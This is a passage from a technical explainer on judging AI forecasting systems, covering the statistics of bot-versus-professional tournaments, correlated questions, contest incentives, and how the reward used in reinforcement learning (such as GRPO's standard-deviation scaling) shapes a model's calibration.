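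The gap that remained in spring was much smaller than the noise. With a standard deviation of 18.2 points, confirming a true gap of 1.25 would take 7.85 × (18.2 / 1.25)², or about 1,650 questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years. If the professionals answered every question in the tournament, it would take about two years, but they would have to spend three times as much time each season, and the bots would be running on different models by the end.

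Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer, which is the probability of a gap at least that large in either direction if the two teams were equal. The spring figure of 0.247 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the professionals' favour, so it can't be compared directly with the summer figure. The two-sided figure for spring is about 0.49.

The table's summer interval is derived from the p-value. A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, nearly twice the spring one. So although the summer gap was smaller, its interval is wider and includes a professional lead of six points, which the spring interval does not. The change from spring to summer, about one point, was well within the noise (p = 0.784).

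#### Counting wins

In the spring results, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the shared questions. If each question were a coin toss between equal teams, a split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, which looks like strong evidence for the professionals.

But counting wins ignores their size, just as accuracy ignores confidence. Suppose an event has a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 5% beats one who says 10% whenever the event doesn't happen, which is nine times out of ten, but the one who says 10% has the better expected score. Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were larger than the professionals' wins, and the two sides' wins nearly cancelled out. The 64% therefore shows that the teams forecast differently, perhaps because the professionals were bolder, but it is poor evidence about which team was better.

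In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and in summer Wilson found that four did. The professionals' individual results are not independent of one another, because they could read each other's forecasts and were all scored on the same outcomes.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

If the professionals really are 1.25 points better, a tournament like the spring one would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in ten. With five questions, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable, even an expert and a beginner.

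This matters for claims of parity, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's claim about ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, correctly explained in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity there meant being statistically indistinguishable. But many people who hear "parity" will think someone has shown that the forecasters being compared are equally good. Metaculus was more careful, warning that its spring result should not be confused with a tie.

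Showing that two forecasters are about equal requires an equivalence test. The evaluator first decides how large a gap would matter in practice, ideally before seeing any results. The test then asks whether the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. In the usual version, the forecasters pass if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% because the test checks each direction separately at the 5% level.)

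The 90% interval for the spring contest runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. The bot team would therefore pass with a margin of 4.5 points and fail with a margin of 4. A forecaster loses 4.3 points by being 14 percentage points off on even-odds questions, an error many users would consider large.

A stricter margin needs many more questions. With the spring standard deviation and a margin of 2 points, the bots would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of passing if the two teams are equal. If the professionals are 1.25 points ahead, the bots are still inside the margin, but the same chance of passing would take about 3,600 questions. Nobody has run a contest between AI systems and professionals on that scale.

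People can disagree about the margin. A bot that costs a few cents per question and scores two points worse than a team of professionals may be a bargain for a company with thousands of routine questions. For a government deciding whether to evacuate a city, that gap may be too large. If the evaluator publishes the interval, both can apply their own margins.

### When questions share a cause

All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but real questions often aren't. A jump in the oil price affects questions about petrol, inflation and airline profits, and a forecaster who foresaw the jump does well on all of them. An evaluator who counts them as three separate successes will overstate the evidence of skill.

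Correlated outcomes are a problem only when they make the score differences correlated. If both forecasters missed the oil shock equally, their errors cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The problem arises when they took different views of the shock.

If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

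*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Here is what a hundred questions are worth:

| Questions per group | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 71 | 33 |
| 20 | 34 | 10 |
| 100 | 9 | 2 |

Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the information in a set of questions when it affects all the questions. In the bottom row, a hundred questions with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

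Metaculus gives some related bot-only questions a weight below 1 so that a cluster of them doesn't dominate the ranking. In spring, it found that the same ten bots would have qualified for the team without the weights, with eighth and tenth place swapped. The questions for the professionals all had a weight of 1, so the interval of −4.87 to 2.37 treats them as independent. If correlations made these 99 questions worth only 70 independent ones, the interval would run from about −5.6 to 3.1.

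Counting how many models improved can also mislead when they all answer the same questions. Metaculus ran eight models, each in a standard version and one that reasons longer before answering. The longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. If each pair were an independent, fair coin toss, this would happen once in 256 times (p = 0.004). But all the pairs answered the same questions, as Metaculus points out, so a batch of questions that happened to suit longer reasoning could have produced most of the eight wins.

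### The hidden coin

Paleka and colleagues give an extreme example of correlated questions. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. Every question in the contest has a two-thirds chance of resolving Yes if the coin lands heads, and a one-third chance if it lands tails. The forecasters know these rules but not how the coin landed.

Before any question resolves, the correct probability for each is 50%, and the honest forecaster gives that answer every time. Two bettors behave as if they knew the coin. One always says two thirds and the other always says one third. Their average log scores, where lower is better, are:

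| Forecaster | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails | Average over both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always two thirds | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always one third | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Always 50% (honest) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Averaged over both outcomes of the coin, the honest forecaster has the best expected score, but given either outcome, one of the bettors has a better one. The honest forecaster wins this three-way contest when the Yes and No resolutions come out nearly even, which happens about 18% of the time with 20 questions and about 4% with 100. More questions lower its chance of winning because they make it clearer which bettor guessed the coin correctly.

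A paired test wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the coin landed heads and the evaluator compares the successful bettor with the honest forecaster over the contest's 1,000 questions. The bettor leads by about 0.057 per question, more than five standard errors. Under the test, the probability of such a lead arising by chance would be less than one in a million, although the bettor only made a lucky guess at a coin toss.

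The error is in counting the questions as independent. The correlation here is one ninth, so by the formula above the contest is equivalent to at most nine independent questions, however many the organisers ask. Nine are far too few to tell the bettors from the honest forecaster.

Paleka and colleagues give the real-world example of a system that has to forecast the politics and economy of 2025 from September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the American presidential election in November. A good forecaster would estimate each probability under both possible winners, then average the two, weighted by each candidate's chances. A system that assumed one winner would have about an even chance of appearing highly skilled across the whole set.

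### Contests reward the wrong thing

Forecasters get their best expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule by reporting what they believe. If only first place wins a prize, that incentive changes, because finishing second earns no more than finishing last. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to "maximize my probability of winning". The winner roughly modeled the contest by dividing the chance that a set of predictions was accurate by the number of competitors who had made similar ones.

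Sempere and Lawsen showed in 2021 that forecasters can improve their chances of winning a contest by submitting forecasts that differ from their honest beliefs, even when the questions' outcomes are uncorrelated. For example, they can bet against the other contestants.

Suppose that 99 honest contestants all say 80% on ten independent questions, each of which really has an 80% chance. Their scores are identical, so a draw among them would give each about a 1% chance of the prize. The hundredth contestant says 100% every time. That contestant's expected Brier score is worse, at 0.20 against 0.16, but they win outright if all ten events happen. The chance of that is about 11%, roughly ten times their chance of winning if they had also said 80%. With 100 questions, the exaggerator wins outright only with nine or fewer misses, when twenty are expected, and the chance falls to about 0.2%. Enough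 independent questions therefore solve this problem, unlike questions that all depend on one hidden coin.

A different prize rule can also remove the incentive to exaggerate. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed awarding one point per question by lottery. A contestant's chance of winning the point rises in proportion to how far their score on the question beats the average of the others' scores. Whoever collects the most points takes the prize. An honest forecast gives the best chance of winning each point because that chance depends directly on a proper score.

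This rule adds luck to the contest. Under it, A has on average a 50.5% chance of winning each point against B. After a hundred questions, A is ahead only slightly more than half the time, compared with nearly 90% of the time if the organisers added up the Brier scores. A would need about 16,000 questions to have a 90% chance of winning the lottery version. The proof that honesty is best also assumes that the events are independent. In the hidden-coin contest, where they are not, the bettor who guessed right has a slightly better chance of every point and still wins over enough questions.

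AI systems may never take prizes into account, and Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind. But when a developer tests fifty versions of a bot on the same questions and keeps the best, the selection works like a contest with a prize for first place. The versions whose forecasts happened to lean the right way on that period's big events will score best, even if nobody designed them to gamble.

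### The winner's curse among 173 bots

The best score in a large field is usually partly luck, so the winner tends to do worse the next time. This is the winner's curse, and the spring tournament shows how to estimate its size.

The ten bots with the highest totals had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 on a scale where the average bot gets zero. Their 95% intervals were about nine points wide, so their standard errors were about 2.3. If all 173 bots had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about six points. The leaders scored two or three times that, so they really were better than the field.

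Metaculus concludes that none of the top ten bots was clearly ahead of the others. If ten equally good bots each had a standard error of 2.3, the best of them would finish about 3.5 points above the group's average by luck alone. The winner, GreeneiBot2, finished 3.0 points above the top ten's average. The ten scores are spread out about as much as chance would spread those of ten equal bots. Comparing pairs of bots question by question might still show that some are better than others, because the published intervals are for each bot on its own.

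A bot is also more likely to get a high average score by luck when it has answered few questions. The average score of a bot called futuresearch would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, which put futuresearch in 41st place. Ranking by total favors bots that answer more questions and so provide stronger evidence of skill.

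Metaculus avoided the winner's curse in its comparison with the professionals by choosing the bot team on bot-only questions, because luck on those questions doesn't carry over to the shared ones. If it had picked the team on the shared questions, the curse would have spoiled the comparison. In a field of 173 equally good bots, the ten with the best results on 99 questions would look about eight points better on average than they really were, which is more than six times the gap between the teams. Only six of the ten bots that qualified were among the ten best on the shared questions.

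The team's size needs the same protection. Metaculus also tried other sizes on the shared questions, and a team of four scored highest. Reporting that team's result would have overstated the bots' skill, because the organisers would have chosen the size for its score on those same questions. Selecting good bots is still worthwhile. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the ten that qualified scored −0.26.

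Research on what makes a bot good faces the same problem. After the spring tournament, Metaculus tested whether 33 features of the bots, such as which model they used, were linked to their scores. Four had p-values below 0.05, but one or two would be expected by chance even if no feature mattered, and none of the four remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest link. Metaculus expects that kind of finding to hold up because the choice of model has mattered in earlier seasons, which is better evidence for it than the spring data.

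### Remedies and what they cost

Adding questions helps less when many of them are alike. Hiring people to write good questions and professionals to answer them is expensive, so benchmarks often use software to generate questions from databases. This produces many questions but little variety. Paleka and colleagues counted 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts. All of those follow one of two templates about whether some kind of violence in a country will exceed its recent average. A system that handles these templates well gains on half the set, but the evaluator learns little about how well it would forecast an election.

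When questions share a hidden cause, adding more of them doesn't help, and the evaluator needs separate periods. In the hidden-coin contest, a bettor gains 0.057 per question by guessing the coin correctly and loses 0.174 by guessing wrong. Over four periods, each with a new coin, the bettor beats the honest forecaster only by guessing right every time, which has a one in sixteen chance. Paleka and colleagues say the date of the forecasts has to vary too, not just the period they cover. If a system makes all its forecasts in September 2024, the presidential election affects every period that follows.

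Four periods are too few to rule out luck in a large field, though. If 173 bots all guessed at random, about eleven would be right four times in a row. The evaluator would have to pick a few candidates first and then test those on new periods.

Collecting results from separate periods also takes time. Backtests could supply them quickly, but the questions have to resolve after a model's training data ends, and developers now release models soon after that date, so the usable window is shrinking. Live testing over four seasons takes more than a year, and the systems change during that time. Metaculus lets developers update their bots even within a season, so a good record over several seasons is evidence about the developer more than about any particular bot.

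A qualifying round, like the one for the bot team, takes little human effort when only bots answer the qualifying questions. The spring tournament used about two thirds of its scored questions this way, and the professionals never had to look at them. But the bots that qualify may not be the best entrants. Cassi's bot missed the team in spring, though it was the fourth-best bot on the questions that the professionals answered.

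The last remedy is to widen the interval to reflect the correlations. The evaluator groups questions that depend on the same event, then runs the bootstrap on whole groups instead of single questions. If the hundred questions that A and B answered came in twenty groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between the score differences within each group, the interval for their gap would widen from −0.005 to 0.025 to roughly −0.018 to 0.038. Detecting the gap would take about 1,400 questions instead of 470.

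Bootstrapping over groups of related questions takes little computation, but someone has to judge which questions belong together. Two evaluators could group a question about Taiwanese chip exports differently, one with trade policy and the other with the AI industry, and get different intervals. The method also works badly with few groups, since a bootstrap over five events has only five units to resample. Evaluators also can't group questions by a shared cause they haven't noticed. A simple extra check is to remove each major event's questions in turn and recalculate the ranking. If the leader falls to fourth place without the questions about one election, its lead depended on that election.

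## Choosing the reward when training a forecaster

A developer can use a score to choose the best of fifty versions of a bot. Reinforcement learning uses a score in the same way to choose among single forecasts thousands of times, adjusting the model slightly after each choice to make forecasts like the better ones more likely. The number it tries to increase is called the reward. Any proper score can serve as the reward if higher values mean better forecasts. But the training algorithm may rescale the score before using it, and the model can then learn to exaggerate even though the developer chose a proper score.

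This kind of training needs questions with known answers, so it is a form of backtest that uses events that resolved after the model's training text ends.

### Learning from a group of forecasts

Most recent work uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 for training on mathematics problems. The model answers the same question several times, typically between 4 and 16. It chooses its words partly at random, so its reasoning and final probability vary. A program calculates a reward for each forecast by comparing it with the recorded outcome, then subtracts the group's average reward to get the forecast's advantage. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. The change applies to the whole response, including the reasoning.

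Suppose a model answers one question four times, with 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the reward is accuracy, all four forecasts earn 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model learns from an accuracy reward only when the group's forecasts fall on both sides of 50%, and even then it learns only which side to choose, not how confident to be.

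With the Brier score as the reward (with its sign reversed), the four forecasts earn −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01 if the event happens. The average is −0.075, and subtracting it gives the first column of advantages:

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Expected advantage if the true probability is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −0.085 | 0.215 | −0.025 |
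| 70% | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| 80% | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.015 |
| 90% | 0.065 | −0.235 | 0.005 |

On any single question, the best forecast is one of the two extremes. But over many questions with a true probability of 80%, the 80% forecast has the highest expected advantage, so the model gradually learns to give it. Subtracting the average does no harm, because it leaves the differences between the four rewards unchanged.

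### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts questions with large and small differences in reward on a common scale.

For forecasts, that standard deviation depends on the outcome. The four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. Dividing by it therefore roughly triples the weight that the Brier score gives to the small benefit of boldness relative to the large penalty for it.

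| Forecast | Divided advantage if the event happens | Divided advantage if it does not | Expected value if the true probability is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −1.50 | 1.28 | −0.94 |
| 70% | −0.26 | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| 80% | 0.62 | −0.39 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 1.14 | −1.40 | 0.64 |

The best report is now 90%, although the true probability is still 80% and the reward is still the Brier score.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the forecast that training now favours. For large groups, the forecast for each outcome is its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the forecasts add up to 1. Here, 0.8/0.057 is about 14.1 and 0.2/0.168 is about 1.2, so training favours a forecast of 14.1/15.3, or 92%, for the outcome whose true probability is 80%.

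The target also moves as the model changes. When a group's forecasts are close together, around some value *r*, the two standard deviations are in the ratio *r* to 1 − *r* for any smooth strictly proper score. Dividing by them makes the target odds equal to the true odds times the model's current odds. For an event with true odds of 4 to 1, the target is correct, at 80%, while the model is forecasting about 50%. Once the model reaches 80%, the target becomes 16 to 1, or 94%. At 94%, it becomes 64 to 1, or 98.5%. The forecast keeps rising until it reaches the highest probability the model can give. Forecasts for events with a true probability below 50% fall to the lowest one in the same way.

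Through all of this the forecast stays on the correct side of 50%, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

### The effect in trained models

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first trained a forecaster on invented data. They made 10,000 Yes/No questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own hidden probability of Yes, and trained a tiny model to choose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category, with the log score as the reward. With standard GRPO, the model ended up forecasting 1% for every category whose probability was below 50% and 99% for every category whose probability was above it.

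They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on real experiments in which biologists turn down one gene in a cell and measure whether a chosen set of other genes changes strongly. They also tried two older algorithms, RLOO and PPO, which don't divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Invented data: calibration error | Invented data: accuracy | Gene experiments: calibration error | Gene experiments: accuracy |
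| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen no difference between the first two rows. But the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on the invented data, because a model that assigns 99% to both a 55% category and a 95% category can no longer rank one above the other.

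The gene result may overstate what would happen in practice. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the standard run at the same point in training as the others, although its reward on validation questions had started falling early. A developer watching that reward would probably have stopped sooner. They also balanced the dataset so that half the answers were Yes. Strong effects are rare in real gene screens, so a laboratory would need to recalibrate even the calibrated models before using their probabilities.

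Ye and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on questions from Polymarket, many of which had several possible answers. Their Brier score adds the squared errors over all the options, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. With the log score as the reward, the model scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every option the same chance scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the model's forecasts worse than they were before training, and slightly worse than giving every option the same chance. The difference in accuracy was not significant.

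With the Brier reward the gap was almost the same, 0.763 against 0.673, but unreadable answers account for about half of it. The model trained with the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188, against 3 for the other model.

Ye and colleagues show that, for questions with several possible answers, the division can flatten a forecast or move probability between options, depending on how the rewards vary. In their runs, it made forecasts too extreme.

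The remedy costs nothing, since the developer only has to leave out the division. The training runs described below do so unless stated otherwise.

### Five proper rewards compared

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of proper score still matters once the division is gone. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, five times on the same 7,076 Yes/No questions, changing only the reward. The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two beta scores, Beta(2,8) for low probabilities and Beta(8,8) for the region around 50%.

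The questions concerned news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and looked 7 to 90 days ahead. Each came with summaries of articles from before the forecast date. Turtel and colleagues then collected five forecasts from each version on each of 965 test questions. Lower is better in every column except the last:

| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
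| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Always forecasting the test set's base rate of 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018, and training with the Brier reward improved the score by another 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031. Training with the Beta(8,8) reward helped less, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.026.

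Only the Brier and log versions did best on the score that trained them. The version trained on the spherical score came third on that score, behind the Brier and log versions. The version trained on Beta(8,8) was the worst of the five trained versions on that score, probably because Beta(8,8) has almost no weight near 0% and 100%. Its weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of its peak, so the reward for an unlikely event barely changes between a forecast of 10% and one of 2%, and the model gets little guidance on most of the questions that resolve No.

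#### Where the gains came from

The bias-information-noise model, which divides forecasting errors by cause, gives different error profiles for versions with similar Brier scores. The figures below are the reductions in Brier score that it attributes to each cause, as a percentage of the untrained forecaster's score. A negative figure means that training made that kind of error worse.

| Reward in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
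| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

For every reward except Beta(8,8), lower bias was clearly the largest gain. Training moved many forecasts towards lower probabilities, and only 27% of the training questions resolved Yes, nearly the same share as in the test set. The models may therefore have partly learned that questions written this way usually resolve No. That helps on other questions from the same source, but not on a set with a different base rate. Platt scaling might have given the untrained model some of the same benefit at almost no cost, but Turtel and colleagues compared their trained versions only with the unmodified model, so it is unclear how much it would have helped.

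The noise column matters to anyone who combines several runs. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained version from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained version from 0.1653 to 0.1627. The untrained model improved from 0.1861 to 0.1788, about a third of the improvement from training. The steadier log-trained version looks like the better choice for a user who will act on a single forecast, and the Brier-trained version looks better for one who can run the model several times.

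#### Repeated runs and limits

The difference of 0.0005 between the two best Brier scores is too small to rely on. Turtel and colleagues repeated training with the log and Brier rewards using three different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. The models trained with the log reward scored between 0.1638 and 0.1670, and those trained with the Brier reward scored between 0.1635 and 0.1682. On average the log reward did slightly better, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reverses the order in the main table. The average AUC was the same for both.

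The log reward still gave better calibration on average (0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier reward), although one of its three runs was no better than the Brier runs. The difference in error profiles was more stable. Across the three seeds, the log reward again produced less bias and noise than the Brier reward, but also less information.

The other three rewards had only one run each, so their places in the table could change with another seed. The experiment also covers only one model, one dataset and one set of training settings, which may suit some rewards better than others. The five versions also used different amounts of computing, with the Beta(8,8) version writing about 2,700 tokens (pieces of words) per forecast and the spherical version about 360.

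Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which trains forecasters on real outcomes and calls this its "core proprietary methodology". They generated the questions with the company's software, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The company benefits if readers conclude that such training works, but it has no obvious stake in which reward ranks first.

### Rewards for an answer and a confidence

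A system that has to name a person or give a fact chooses its answer as well as its confidence, so the reward has to encourage both a good answer and an honest confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of one point for a correct answer, minus the usual Brier penalty on the confidence. This is the same formula as the repaired chosen-answer score, which has an expected value of *p*² when the model honestly reports a probability *p* of being right.

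The log score doesn't work in the same role. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model also receives the log score (with its sign reversed) for its confidence. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% earns exactly 0. The model scores higher on average by answering wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Clipping the probability in the log score at 0.001 and raising the reward for a correct answer to at least 6.9 points would remove the problem. Yes/No forecasts don't have this problem because the model has no answer to choose.

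Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have too little evidence. Training with the accuracy reward alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by claiming complete confidence in every answer. Training with the combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03.

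Adding a second model can achieve much of that improvement without changing the reward. Damani and colleagues trained one to estimate whether each answer from the accuracy-trained model was right, and its calibration error was 0.07. This approach requires running two large models. Asking the accuracy-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

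Calibration was much worse outside the training material. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the combined reward had a calibration error of 0.21, lower than the 0.46 for the model trained for accuracy and the 0.40 for the original model. But an average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large for anyone who has to act on the model's probabilities.

#### When the reward discourages guessing

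When Chandak and colleagues used the repaired score to train Qwen3-8B to forecast open-ended questions, the model learned to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of cases. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025, so training did little to encourage such guesses. The researchers fixed this by adding an extra point for a correct answer, which makes the expected reward *p* + *p*².

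| Chance of being right | Expected reward, repaired score | Expected reward, with the extra point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.96 |

The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the forecaster still gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, accuracy rose and the calibration-sensitive score stayed the same on the validation questions. Training on accuracy alone gave a negative average on that score, which is worse than always reporting a confidence of zero.

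Whether answering "Unknown" 40% of the time is a fault depends on the use. A research forecaster should give its best guess on a hard question, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right may be worth following up. An assistant that did the same without displaying its confidence would give users more wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest that such a product could replace any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know", so the threshold can be chosen after training.

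### Learning from single outcomes

The reward for a forecast is calculated from whether the event happened, not from its true probability. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecast of 90% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 80% by 0.03 when the event happens, which is four times out of five, and a worse one by 0.17 when it doesn't. The honest forecast of 80% is better by 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.08. By the formula for the number of questions needed to compare two forecasters, it takes about 500 questions like this one to show reliably that 80% is the better forecast.

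If the trainer knew the true probability, this noise would disappear. Rewarding the four forecasts for their closeness to 80% would give advantages of −0.025, 0.005, 0.015 and 0.005 on every question, the same values that single outcomes give on average.

Levy's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025) compared training on known probabilities with training on random outcomes. It used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. One copy of a small model was rewarded for being close to the answer. A second was rewarded for being close to a random outcome, which was 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. A third was rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format. After 512 problems, the first copy gave the original answer about 75% of the time, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%,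 so random outcomes were, if anything, worse than no feedback on the answer.

Levy still divided by the standard deviation, though, which rewards moving away from the middle of the scale, where all these answers lie. In a note from October 2026, he regrets this and says it weakens his results on outcomes. The same flaw may have contributed to another of his experiments, in which models that learned from real outcomes came to forecast 50% for every question. Turtel and colleagues used thousands of questions and no division, and their results show that a model can learn from single outcomes.

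Levy instead trained on the prices of the 512 busiest Polymarket questions. This improved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average log score against those prices from 1.66 to 0.42 (lower is better), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 on the same questions. The method gives clean feedback quickly, but a model that learned the prices perfectly would only match the market. Because the scores measure agreement with prices, they don't show whether the small model forecasts events better than Claude.

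Chandak and colleagues reduce the noise by adding open-ended questions to the training set. Bad reasoning has about an even chance of reaching the right side of a Yes/No question, but it almost never gives the right answer to an open-ended question such as who will become prime minister, so a correct answer there is much stronger evidence of good reasoning. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised a model's score on other open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while 20,000 Yes/No questions raised it only to 0.004. But the open-ended questions alone didn't improve the model on Yes/No questions from Metaculus, so the final training set contains both kinds.

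Wrongly recorded outcomes add more noise. When Chandak and colleagues gave a larger model the source articles, it reproduced 95% of the recorded answers, so as many as one in twenty of those answers may be wrong or ambiguous. Training on such records teaches a model to keep its forecasts a few percentage points short of certainty.

### Leakage between training questions

Training can also leak answers from one question to another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and later on who won the primaries, so it can work out the second answer from the first. The reward then favours recalling facts over weighing evidence. It also favours near-certainty, because a recalled answer is nearly certain, and neither habit helps on questions about the future.

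Sorting the questions by date partly avoids this. But the model then reaches February's questions just after training on January's events, so it is trained to forecast a few weeks ahead and never a year ahead. Sorting also works only on the first pass through the data. Chandak and colleagues' final run made five passes, so from the second pass onwards the model had already trained on every outcome. They report no notable difference between training on sorted and shuffled questions. This suggests the leak was small for their questions, which come from separate news articles, but it may be larger for sets with many questions about the same event.

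Ye and colleagues deliberately have the model forecast each training event on several dates as news accumulates, which turns 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. This gave a Brier score of 0.626 on later questions, against 0.668 for training on one date per event, and it helped most on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. One drawback is that a model may train on a forecast dated a day before the event resolves, when the news nearly settles the answer, and then on a forecast of the same event dated three weeks earlier. All the tasks for one event also share its outcome, so one surprising result pushes several forecasts in the same direction.

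A training question can leak its own answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected from their generated set contained the answer. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. Removing the leaks made training useful, and adding the other quality checks gave better results with only 10,000 questions.

Filtering can't fix the separate problem of questions that share a hidden cause. In the hidden-coin contest, if the coin landed heads, the reward steadily pushes the model towards 67%, although the right forecast beforehand was 50%. More questions from the same period make the push stronger. Similarly, a model trained on questions from one year learns to expect years like it. Developers therefore need questions from many periods, but the model's training cutoff limits how far back they can go.

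### Results on later questions

As with recalibration, the test questions should be later than the training questions. Turtel and colleagues describe their 965 test questions as held out, but do not say they came later than the training questions, so their gains could be smaller on new events.

Chandak and colleagues used training data up to April 2025 and tested on events from May to August, drawn from news outlets not in the training set. Their 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, beat GPT-OSS-120B on the repaired score. On Yes/No questions from Metaculus, it did better than the model it was trained from but worse than GPT-OSS-120B. Its scores declined month by month as the test events got further from the training period.

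Ye and colleagues later applied the same training recipe to GLM-4.5-Air and tested the model on events from March to May 2026. The training improved its Brier score on one benchmark from 0.612 to 0.583 and worsened it on the other from 0.731 to 0.765. They suggest that the recipe does worse because the model trains on a fixed set of articles and never practises searching. The trained model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Converting its answers also worsens its scores, because OpenForecaster gives one answer and one confidence, and Ye and colleagues had to split the remaining probability equally among the other options.

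Their own system, AlphaBet, trains the model to search as well as to forecast, and it improved on both benchmarks. To find the source of the gain, they gave several models the articles AlphaBet had found and, separately, those the untrained model had found. Better articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, while better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities.

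Even so, the trained system did much worse than the Polymarket crowd. Its log score was worse by 0.40 per forecast, so it typically gave the eventual outcome about two thirds of the probability the crowd gave it on the same date. The untrained model typically gave it about half of the crowd's probability. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the system, because it could read only an archive of English-language news.

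These tests replay past events, and live tournaments are harder. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that the most successful approach in live tournaments had so far been an off-the-shelf model such as Gemini 3 or GPT-5 with a specialised program to gather information. To Mantic's knowledge, nobody had trained those models specifically for forecasting. A small model may improve with such training and still forecast worse than a much stronger general model, so a developer choosing between the two should compare them on the same new questions.
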